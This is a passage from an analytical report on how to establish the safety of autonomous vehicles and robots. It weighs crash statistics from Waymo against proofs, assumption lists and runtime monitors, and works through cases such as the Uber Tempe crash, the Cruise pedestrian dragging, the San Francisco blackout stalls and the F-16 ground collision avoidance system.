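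The saving depends on emergencies being no more common where braking is poor. On real roads they probably are more common there, because rain causes both emergencies and poor braking. The model also covers only one cause of collisions. A test of the whole car includes every cause that occurs during the test, even those nobody thought of, and this is the sceptics' best argument for real miles.

### What robotaxis have shown so far

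Alphabet's Waymo publishes its crashes and the miles its cars drive without a human driver. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports 271 million driverless miles in September 2026. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives a 95% reduction for serious crashes.

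Waymo's total of 271 million miles is very close to RAND's 275 million, but it doesn't settle whether the cars' death rate is below the national rate. At the national rate, about three deaths would occur over that distance, so even a record with none would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo also combines deaths with serious injuries in its main crash categories, and it advises against comparing its cars with the national average because crash rates differ so much from place to place.

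The evidence on injuries is much stronger. In June, Waymo (2026) published an analysis of its first 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, provides an independent check in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the institute's main result.

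| Analysis | Type of crash | Driverless, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Waymo | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |
| IIHS | Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

Both analyses count crashes regardless of who caused them. For the human drivers' figures, Waymo uses police reports and mileage from the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human drivers' injury rate upward, because a government study estimated that 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police.

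That last step slightly favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles and the reduction would be 73%.

Empty cars could also bias the comparison, because a car with a human driver always has somebody in it who can get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. If half of all the miles in Waymo's analysis were empty and, as an extreme case, every injury crash happened in the other half, the rate with passengers would be 1.42 per million miles, still 64% below the human figure. Even with both corrections, the reduction would be 47%.

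The figure for serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo counts 47 fewer than expected, a 94% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. A count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance, so the true reduction could be as low as 83%, which would still be large.

The IIHS researchers had a different problem, because companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. With 64 crashes, the range for the reduction is about 60% to 76%,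 allowing only for chance. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the researchers' judgement about what people would report. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

The results for single cities vary widely. IIHS found a reduction of 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the driverless cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers, though they had driven few miles there. Waymo's injury figures put the cities in the opposite order, with a reduction of 62% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco. The two analyses cover different periods and types of crash, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the percentages depend heavily on the human rate used for comparison. Waymo's own injury rate varies only between 0.57 and 0.93 per million miles from city to city, while the human rate it uses ranges from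 2.03 to 7.25.

These problems are too small to account for the overall result. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places and conditions where they have driven, and no proof about a model could have established this.

### What the miles take for granted

Predictions from operating data also rely on assumptions, the simplest being that future driving will resemble past driving. The same corridor robot was more dangerous in a building where more people stepped into its path. Similarly, a car's crash rate can rise when its company expands to a rainier city.

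Waymo says the cities in its analysis get no significant snow, so the 220 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo's reductions also differ by type of crash. Its cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 340, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 73 and 139, a reduction of 48%. In a city where rear-end crashes make up a larger share of the total, the overall reduction would probably be smaller.

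The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers keep changing its software. Suppose 271 million miles without a death were spread evenly over 30 versions. Each version would have about 9 million miles, which on their own support only the claim that its death rate is below 33 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate. The miles driven by earlier versions are still some evidence about the current one, because most of the software stays the same and most changes are meant to improve it. How much evidence they provide depends on what each change can affect. To work that out, engineers have to understand how the software behaves, which requires the modelling that the sceptics distrust.

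Developers can test a new version in simulation before it drives on a road. They can replay thousands of recorded situations to see whether it handles them at least as well as the old version did, and they can simulate far more miles than any fleet could drive. Smith objects that a simulator is built from a model, so it cannot test whether that model fits the world.

The real death rate is the sum of two rates, one for causes that the simulator reproduces and one for causes that it leaves out. If the car drives 10 billion simulated miles without a death, the first rate is below 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, provided the simulator gives those causes their true frequencies. Only real driving provides evidence about the second rate, and 271 million real miles without a death would limit it to 1.1 per 100 million miles, so the simulation would hardly improve the limit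 on the total.

Engineers can check a simulator against recorded drives by conformance testing, treating the simulator as the model. Agreement is evidence that the simulator is accurate in the kinds of situation recorded, but engineers mainly use simulators to explore situations that are rare or have never occurred.

The decision to begin real-world testing also has to be made before any results from it are available. When Waymo's cars first drove without a person at the wheel, the company had no driverless miles to justify the decision and could rely only on other evidence, such as supervised driving, simulation and reasoning about what might go wrong. A robotaxi company can start with a few cars in easy conditions and expand as the record grows, because the harm from a single crash is limited in scale. Smith, by contrast, was writing about a planned missile defence system with an estimated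 ten million lines of code, and hoped it would never be tested in use.

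## Whether all the assumptions can be written down

Design-time proofs, runtime monitors and assured world models all need a list of assumptions, because engineers can't test or monitor a condition that nobody has stated. Sceptics reply that the dangerous assumptions are the ones nobody listed. Their best example is the early-warning station that mistook the moon for a missile attack.

The proof about the stopping car uses a single number for braking, so the assumption "the car brakes at 8 m/s² or better" covers rain, ice, spilled oil, wet leaves, worn tyres and any other cause of a longer stopping distance, including those nobody has thought of. The sceptics would be right if the list of assumptions had to name every such cause, because nobody could finish it. A theorem prover also rejects a proof that needs an unstated condition on the model's own quantities, so in this narrow sense the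 list behind a finished proof is always complete.

A prover cannot check whether the model contains the right quantities. The braking model has a car, an obstacle and a distance between them. It assumes that the sensors report everything the car must not hit, and that nothing pushes the car from behind. The model applies to the real world only if conditions like these hold, and the disagreement is about whether engineers can find them all.

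### What researchers write down

Li and colleagues studied which assumptions researchers state. Of their 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and sorted them in three rounds:

1. They read each paper for its guarantees, the assumptions behind them, and any statement of what happens if an assumption fails. Phrases such as "given" and "provided that" counted as signs of an assumption, not just the word "assume".
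2. They developed labels for 14 kinds of assumption and 9 kinds of guarantee, merging and splitting them until new examples fitted. They also tried to write each assumption as a formula and noted which mathematical features it needed.
3. They grouped the 14 kinds of assumption into four categories. To check consistency, they coded a sample of 10–20% twice.

One assumption can have several labels, so the shares below are percentages of 637 labels, not of the 423 assumptions.

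| Category | What it covers | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the system and how well it fits, including neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Other agents, human behaviour, faults, and outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Physical laws, starting conditions, limits of motors and brakes, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | Sensor noise and delay, reliability of object detection | 8.5% |

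The last row amounts to about 54 labels, or roughly one for every two papers. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare. The few that Li and colleagues found mostly described properties fixed during training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Most papers treated a network like any other smooth function.

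Assumptions about sensing can be precise. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and Ozay (2021) that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. If k = 2 and m = 10, a monitor could check this by counting the missing measurements in every 10 consecutive ones.

People assigned the survey's labels by judgement, and the broadest label, "system abstraction", may include some assumptions that are really about sensors or networks. The search terms and the requirement that a paper contain an explicit guarantee probably favoured papers about modelling. Researchers may also omit assumptions to save space, and a company may document conditions that no academic paper mentions. The main limit for the sceptics' question is that a survey of papers misses assumptions that cannot be inferred from the text. The survey provides good evidence that researchers often omit conditions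 they could have stated, but little evidence about conditions that nobody could have foreseen.

### Where verified software has failed

Bugs in verified programs are more direct evidence, because each one shows a false or missing assumption. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several servers that must give consistent answers even when some crash. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

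| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between the verified code and the network, disk or memory | 11 | The server expects a whole request to arrive at once and crashes when only part of it does |
| Specification | 2 | The specification does not forbid carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashes, the tool reports that the program is correct |
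| Verified protocol (the rules that keep the servers consistent) | 0 | – |

Researchers spent more than eight months searching the verified systems for bugs, looking specifically for protocol bugs, and found no protocol bugs. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs. They warn against comparing the bug totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems suggests that the proofs were effective.

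Some of the 16 bugs came from assumptions that people had written down. Chapar's proof assumes a reliable network, but that assumption was false because its code sent updates with UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. When the researchers reported the resulting errors, the developers replied that the guarantee holds if the stated communication properties hold.

Another bug fits the sceptics' argument better. When one Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it to catch up ran out of stack memory and crashed. The code that crashed had been generated from verified source code, but the proof did not cover stack memory.

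Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing toolkit that detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but not this one. They designed it after finding the bugs, so that count doesn't predict how many new bugs it would find. Still, most of the bugs were in interface components of only a few hundred lines, which suggests where to look for missing assumptions.

Later cases mostly show the same pattern. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent ran a verified compression library on more than 105 million test inputs. It found one bug in the programming language's runtime software and one in an unverified file reader. But Symbolic Software (2026), a company in a dispute with the makers of a verified cryptography library, reports two errors in that library's mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof described as complete. So errors can also occur in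 the part that is supposed to be proved.

These studies are a reason to test the boundary between the verified part of an autonomous system and everything else, but they don't show how often an unlisted assumption would cause an accident. The boundary is also harder to examine in a car. A developer can read in the UDP documentation that messages may get lost, but no documentation lists everything a pedestrian may do.

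### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

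| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
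| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and assumed they would stay still. It did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but it could still use their previous positions to predict a crossing if their classification stayed the same. As the woman walked steadily across the road, the software kept changing her classification and discarding the positions that showed she was moving.

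The car had enough room to stop. It was about 74 m away 3.9 seconds before the impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within these limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s stops in about 52 m, including half a second to react. By the time the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, stopping would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. The software then suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Braking could still have reduced the force of the impact, but Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable.

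Jha and colleagues blame the crash on a poor world model, which changed with each new classification and took no account of what the software had already learned. They also argue that safety-critical systems often fail in cases nobody anticipated. The crash is a weak example of this, because people at Uber had anticipated pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Operators' training covered such pedestrians, and some operators told investigators that they had occasionally encountered them. If somebody had written "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" on a list of assumptions, any of these people could have said that it was false.

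The assumption behind discarding the positions is less obvious. Discarding them does little harm if classifications rarely change, but few people would think to list that as a safety assumption. A careful list could still have covered the problem with an assumption about its effect, that the predicted paths always include the one the object takes. Engineers can test this on recorded drives by comparing each prediction with where the object went next. They wouldn't have needed a recording of a pedestrian, because any moving car that the software reclassified and then predicted to be stationary would have been a counterexample.

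Uber's test cars had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times, more than half a million miles, before the crash. That driving either didn't reveal the fault or didn't lead anyone to fix it, so the crash is also evidence against relying on miles alone. Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions and to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran a later version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, this version recognised the pedestrian at 88 m and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact.

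The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than either of these design choices. It named Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor. The crash therefore shows that a company can know about a danger without making its software deal with it, but not that a complete list of assumptions is impossible.

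### How the industry tries to complete the list

Hazard analysis replaces the open question "What have we forgotten?" with many narrow ones. In one common method, developed in the chemical industry, a team goes through every signal in a design and asks what would happen if it were missing, late, too large or wrong. Asking what happens if an object's classification keeps changing would have revealed that the system discarded the object's earlier positions. But the team can only ask about signals in its diagram, and the diagram for an early-warning station may not include the moon.

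The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm caused by systems in which nothing is broken. This applies to the car in Tempe, which reported no sensor or system failure on its last trip. The standard covers two sources of such harm, an inadequate specification and components that do not perform well enough. The 2022 edition is still current, and ISO had a second edition at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

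The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers can redesign the system to handle a known hazardous scenario, or exclude it from the operational design domain. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios using analysis, simulation and road tests, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small. The standard therefore allows a car to go on sale with an incomplete list of hazardous scenarios. The difficulty is estimating how many remain unknown.

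The engineering association IEEE has a standard, IEEE 2846, for the narrower subject of assumptions about other road users. IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* describes it as a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable behaviors" that developers must consider in certain scenarios. IEEE (2026) published an amendment in May 2026 that adds scenarios and types of road user. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, helps developers decide which assumptions apply in a given scene and what values to use, such as how hard another car may brake. IEEE states that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

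A shared minimum list makes it harder to forget ordinary behaviour, such as a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block. It helps less with behaviour that people might not consider reasonably foreseeable, such as a driver going the wrong way on a freeway.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, shows how much can depend on a few such values. Jha and colleagues summarise its aim as never causing an accident, whatever other vehicles do. One rule sets the distance to the car ahead. Leaving out any acceleration during the reaction time, it is

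v·τ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c),

where v is the car's own speed, τ its reaction time and b the braking it can rely on. The speed of the car ahead is u, and c is the hardest that car is assumed to brake. The last term is the distance the car ahead needs to stop, which the car behind can also use.

If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 s, and b and c are both 8 m/s², the rule gives a distance of 10 m. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the distance rises to 15 m. Both results assume that only brakes will stop the car ahead. If it runs into an overturned truck, it may stop almost at once, and the car behind needs nearly the full 35 m. An engineer who reviewed only the value of c could miss this, because the mistake is assuming that the car ahead always needs a braking distance.

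Keeping 35 m from every car ahead would cover this case, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Developers may therefore leave a danger out of their rules even after identifying it.

### What would settle the question

Investigators could record, for each incident, whether the assumption that failed was missing from the developer's list or was listed but false. For this to be reliable, developers would have to file their lists before the incidents, because almost any missing assumption looks obvious afterwards and a company could claim to have known it all along. Of the failures described so far, Chapar's network assumption was listed but false, while Verdi's proof left out stack memory. The Tempe crash shows why a dated list is necessary, since Uber trained its operators for a danger that its software was not designed to expect.

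Statistics can help estimate how many assumptions are still missing. Suppose two teams list a system's assumptions independently. One finds 40 and the other 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the assumptions, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. Together the teams found 46, so about four are missing. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same assumptions, which is likely if they have similar training.

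Incident records avoid part of this problem because their cases come from real events. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next incident will have a new cause at roughly the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the number of incidents. If 30 causes have appeared only once in 200 incidents, the chance is about 15%. If the figure falls to 4% after 1,000 incidents, the list of known causes is closer to complete.

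Whether a fleet's incident rate falls as engineers fix the causes they find depends on how many rare causes there are. Compare two fleets that each have one incident per 100,000 miles. In the first, ten causes each produce one incident per million miles. In the second, a thousand causes each produce one per 100 million miles. After 10 million miles, each fleet has had about 100 incidents. In the first fleet, all ten causes have almost certainly produced at least one incident, so engineers can work on every cause. In the second, only about 95 of the thousand causes have produced one, and fixing all of these would lower the incident rate by less than 10%.

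Advocates of written assumptions expect real systems to resemble the first fleet, at least when engineers describe assumptions by their effects. Fixing how the model represents braking, for example, deals with rain, oil and leaves together. Sceptics expect real systems to resemble the second fleet. The count should also reflect how much harm each cause can do, because one unlisted cause could do more harm than hundreds of minor incidents. Developers would have to start a new count whenever they change the operational design domain.

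## Whether a violation can be caught in time and answered safely

A complete list of assumptions protects nobody unless the system can respond when one of them fails. The monitor has to detect the violation and the fallback has to make the system safe before anyone gets hurt:

t_detect + t_switch + t_fallback < t_harm.

t_detect is the time from the violation to the alarm, t_switch is the time the fallback needs to take control, and t_fallback is the time it then needs to reach a safe state. t_harm is the time from the violation to the harm if the system continues unchanged.

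This condition is stricter than necessary for a braking car, because the car slows down as it brakes. It is therefore better to compare distances than times. Suppose something blocks the road 50 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop, so it can use the other 25 m, or 1.25 s, to detect the obstacle and switch to the brakes. Comparing times would leave none for detection, because the car would reach the obstacle in 2.5 s at constant speed and also takes 2.5 s to stop.

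Developers can also gain time by making the car drive more slowly. On a wet road, for example, a car that detects obstacles at 50 m is limited to 65 km/h, or to 54 km/h if its monitor needs one more second.

### Why some violations take longer to detect

The betting monitor on the windy line took about 67 steps to raise an alarm. At ten observations a second, that is 6.7 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 134 m. Braking on a dry road takes another 25 m, so the car could stop in time only if the danger were at least 159 m away when the violation began.

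A yes-or-no condition can be much quicker to check than a probability. If a proof assumes braking of 8 m/s² and the brakes deliver only 5 at full pressure, one accurate measurement is enough to refute the assumption. Detecting a shift in a probability takes many observations, and small shifts take disproportionately more. If the wind had raised the robot's success rate to 0.90 instead of 0.95, the best possible bet would have needed about 275 steps instead of 59, and the car travels 550 m in 275 steps. Reading the sensors more often helps only if each reading adds new evidence, and a gust that lasts a second affects every reading taken in that second.

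Slow detection is acceptable if the violation does no harm at first. Suppose it starts to rain, a monitor takes 6.7 s to establish that the road has lost grip, and the car needs to brake hard only once in 100,000 miles. The chance that it needs to brake hard in the 134 m it travels during that time is less than one in a million. Even if rain made emergencies a hundred times as common, the chance would stay below one in 10,000. This reasoning doesn't apply to a patch of ice on a bend, where the car needs grip at the moment it loses it.

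Even a yes-or-no monitor works from readings taken at intervals, and a condition that held at the last reading may fail a moment later. At ten readings a second, the car can travel 2 m before the next reading. If engineers know how fast a quantity can change, they can add a margin. A gap that closes at no more than 22 m/s shrinks by at most 2.2 m between readings, so the monitor should raise its alarm 2.2 m early. The bound δ in ModelPlex serves the same purpose. Grip has no such limit on how fast it can change, because a road can go from dry asphalt to ice within a metre, and a sensor at the wheels can register the ice only once the car is on it.

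### Errors that the monitor shares

A monitor may also miss a violation, and is most likely to do so when it uses the same sensors as the main system. Suppose the main system and the monitor each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if a tenth of the main system's errors come from glare or a dirty lens that also blinds the monitor, both miss the same pedestrian about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

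Separate sensors reduce this problem but don't remove it. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that redundant components may still share software, communication, calibration or a power supply.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

The best-known success is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It guards against a pilot flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, for instance after losing consciousness in a tight turn. In Simplex architecture terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller, and the assumption is that the pilot will pull up in time.

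The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. It therefore intervenes based on whether the recovery can still work, regardless of whether the pilot has made a mistake.

If gravity offsets about 1 g of the 5 g, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s takes 2.7 s to pull up and loses about 140 m of height. It loses another 100 m for each second the pull-up is delayed. Triggering the pull-up 2 s earlier than necessary would make the system intervene 200 m higher and interrupt many low attacks that the pilot had under control.

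Preventing such interruptions was a design requirement. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, requires the system to prevent ground collisions and to activate only when necessary to prevent one. Triggering late meets both requirements, as long as the recovery is reliable. In the first save, in 2014, a pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. The system acted "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes another case, in which the system recovered the aircraft of a trainee who had passed out from the g-forces.

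Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Neither page has a date, so one count may be older. The laboratory also says that crashes of this type account for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which would avert almost three quarters of all F-16 deaths. A list of saves can't confirm this claimed capability, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily.

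Still, these pilots would probably have died without the system. A climb is a good fallback because the sky above the aircraft is usually empty and the ground doesn't move. The terrain map doesn't depend on what the pilot sees, so a disoriented pilot and the monitor are unlikely to make the same mistake. Engineers also know precisely how an F-16 responds to its controls. The fallback has its own assumptions, such as a correct map and enough speed to climb, but they are few and engineers can check them in advance.

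The aviation standard ASTM F3269 sets out this pattern for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. It surrounds the complex function with simpler parts: a check on incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers have to assure these simpler parts to a level that fits the danger, but they don't have to assure the complex function to that level. The developers of each aircraft still have to show that its monitor triggers early enough for the recovery to succeed.

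### A robotaxi that pulled over

No direction on a road is always empty. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car steered right and braked hard but still hit her before stopping.

After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. This fallback depended on the location of the impact, the other people or vehicles involved, and the apparent severity. In this case, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging the woman underneath about 20 feet.

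Pulling over is safe only if nobody is lying under or in front of the car. A Cruise robotaxi's software detected that the car had hit a pedestrian, but not that this assumption had failed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her. It also had the car's position wrong and did not identify that the car was already in the lane next to the curb.

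The car had already stopped and could have stayed there, so lack of time was not the problem. The fallback failed because it relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. Staying stopped would have been safe even if the car didn't know where she was, and Cruise's software update would have kept it stopped.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one. A test with a dummy on the ground could have revealed the fault much sooner, but only if someone had thought to start the pull-over from that situation.

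### A fleet that waited for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

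Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account in January. Its systems detected some dark signals as early as noon, and the cars had no notable problems for hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and took longer to answer. A car waits until its request is answered, so some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

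The cars recognised the dark signals correctly, but the assumption that an assistant would answer promptly failed. It had held while only a few cars needed help at once. Suppose a team can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to get an answer. A fallback that works for any single car can therefore fail when one event makes many cars use it at once.

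Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and Waymo notes that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as vehicles. It also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

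Fortune (2025) quotes the autonomous-vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". This matches Waymo's account, but whether the failure was in software or operations matters little to the ambulance crew. If a car's safe response depends on remote assistants, their capacity is part of the safety argument. At a public hearing, Waymo declined to say how many vehicles it had per remote operator, so outsiders can't calculate how large an outage the system could handle.

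Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. This could also have made the fallback fail, because one event can both create the need for help and cut the connection to the people who could give it.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send them less often. These changes deal with power cuts, but an earthquake or a large fire could produce a surge of different requests.

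### Flooded roads and closed lanes

A 2026 recall concerned a violation that the car detected but did not respond to strongly enough. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but drove on.

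The design in effect assumed that slowing down was enough for water on a faster road. The report doesn't explain why the car did not stop, but most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops for every puddle at 40 mph risks being hit from behind. The report also doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water. A car at that speed needs about 49 m to stop on a wet road, so the distance would show whether the car had too little time to stop or only lacked a rule that required it.

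As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day, using weather restrictions and map changes to stop cars from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of floods on faster roads. The check now happens when a safe state is easy to reach, since a car that hasn't left the depot can stay there. But the restriction depends on predicting where floods will occur. SFist (2026) reports that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

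A second recall shows that a fallback cannot start if the system fails to detect the violation. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May. In Phoenix, six drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. Near San Francisco, seven drove between the cones that closed a lane, because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

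Waymo updated its software in June to recognise such zones better and to slow down when the car might be in one, then returned to the freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the operations an "imminent hazard", and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

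### How much weight a monitor can carry

The case for monitored proofs is strongest where a safe state is easy to reach and recognise. An F-16 can climb, an overfull tank can drain, and an inspection robot in a closed store can stop. Mitsch and Platzer's position seems right for such systems, as long as the fallback still works after the violation.

Elsewhere, monitoring cannot provide most of the assurance argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping can itself be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with a person. For a robotaxi, the right response depends on the situation. It should stay put if a person is under the car but clear the intersection for an ambulance, and it should stop before deep water but not before a puddle. To choose correctly, the fallback needs much of the perception and judgement it was supposed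 to replace, which makes it too complex to trust on its own.

These failures don't invalidate Waymo's low injury rate, which already reflects how well or badly its monitors and fallbacks worked over 220 million miles. They show that the evidence that its cars are safe has to come largely from that record, which provides little information about rare events affecting a whole fleet.

For a given system, engineers could settle much of the dispute by measuring five quantities:

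crashes per million miles = V·(m + (1 − m)·r) + F·h.

V is the number of violations per million miles that would cause a crash if the system did not respond. m is the share of these that the monitor misses or detects too late, and r is the share of the rest in which the fallback fails. F is the number of false alarms per million miles, and h is the chance that an unnecessary fallback causes a crash.

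Suppose V is 100, m is 1% and r is 0.5%. The first part is then about 1.5 crashes per million miles, compared with 100 without the monitor. If the monitor also raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles, and one in 1,000 sudden stops on a freeway causes a crash, false alarms add another 1.0 per million miles. On a quiet street, where perhaps one such stop in 100,000 causes a crash, they add only 0.01. Whether the monitor is good enough can therefore depend on the road.

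Staged tests can measure m and r with far less effort than ordinary driving can. About 300 staged violations without a missed or late alarm would support an m below 1%, and about 600 successful fallbacks would support an r below 0.5%. The tests have to run the fallback while the assumption is false, for example by braking on real ice, and start it from situations in which alarms actually occur. For a fleet, they also have to include many vehicles needing help at once. F can be measured fairly quickly in ordinary driving, but measuring h takes thousands of stops in real traffic.

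V is the hardest to measure, because it includes violations that nobody has listed. For those, m is 100% unless an alarm meant for something else happens to go off.
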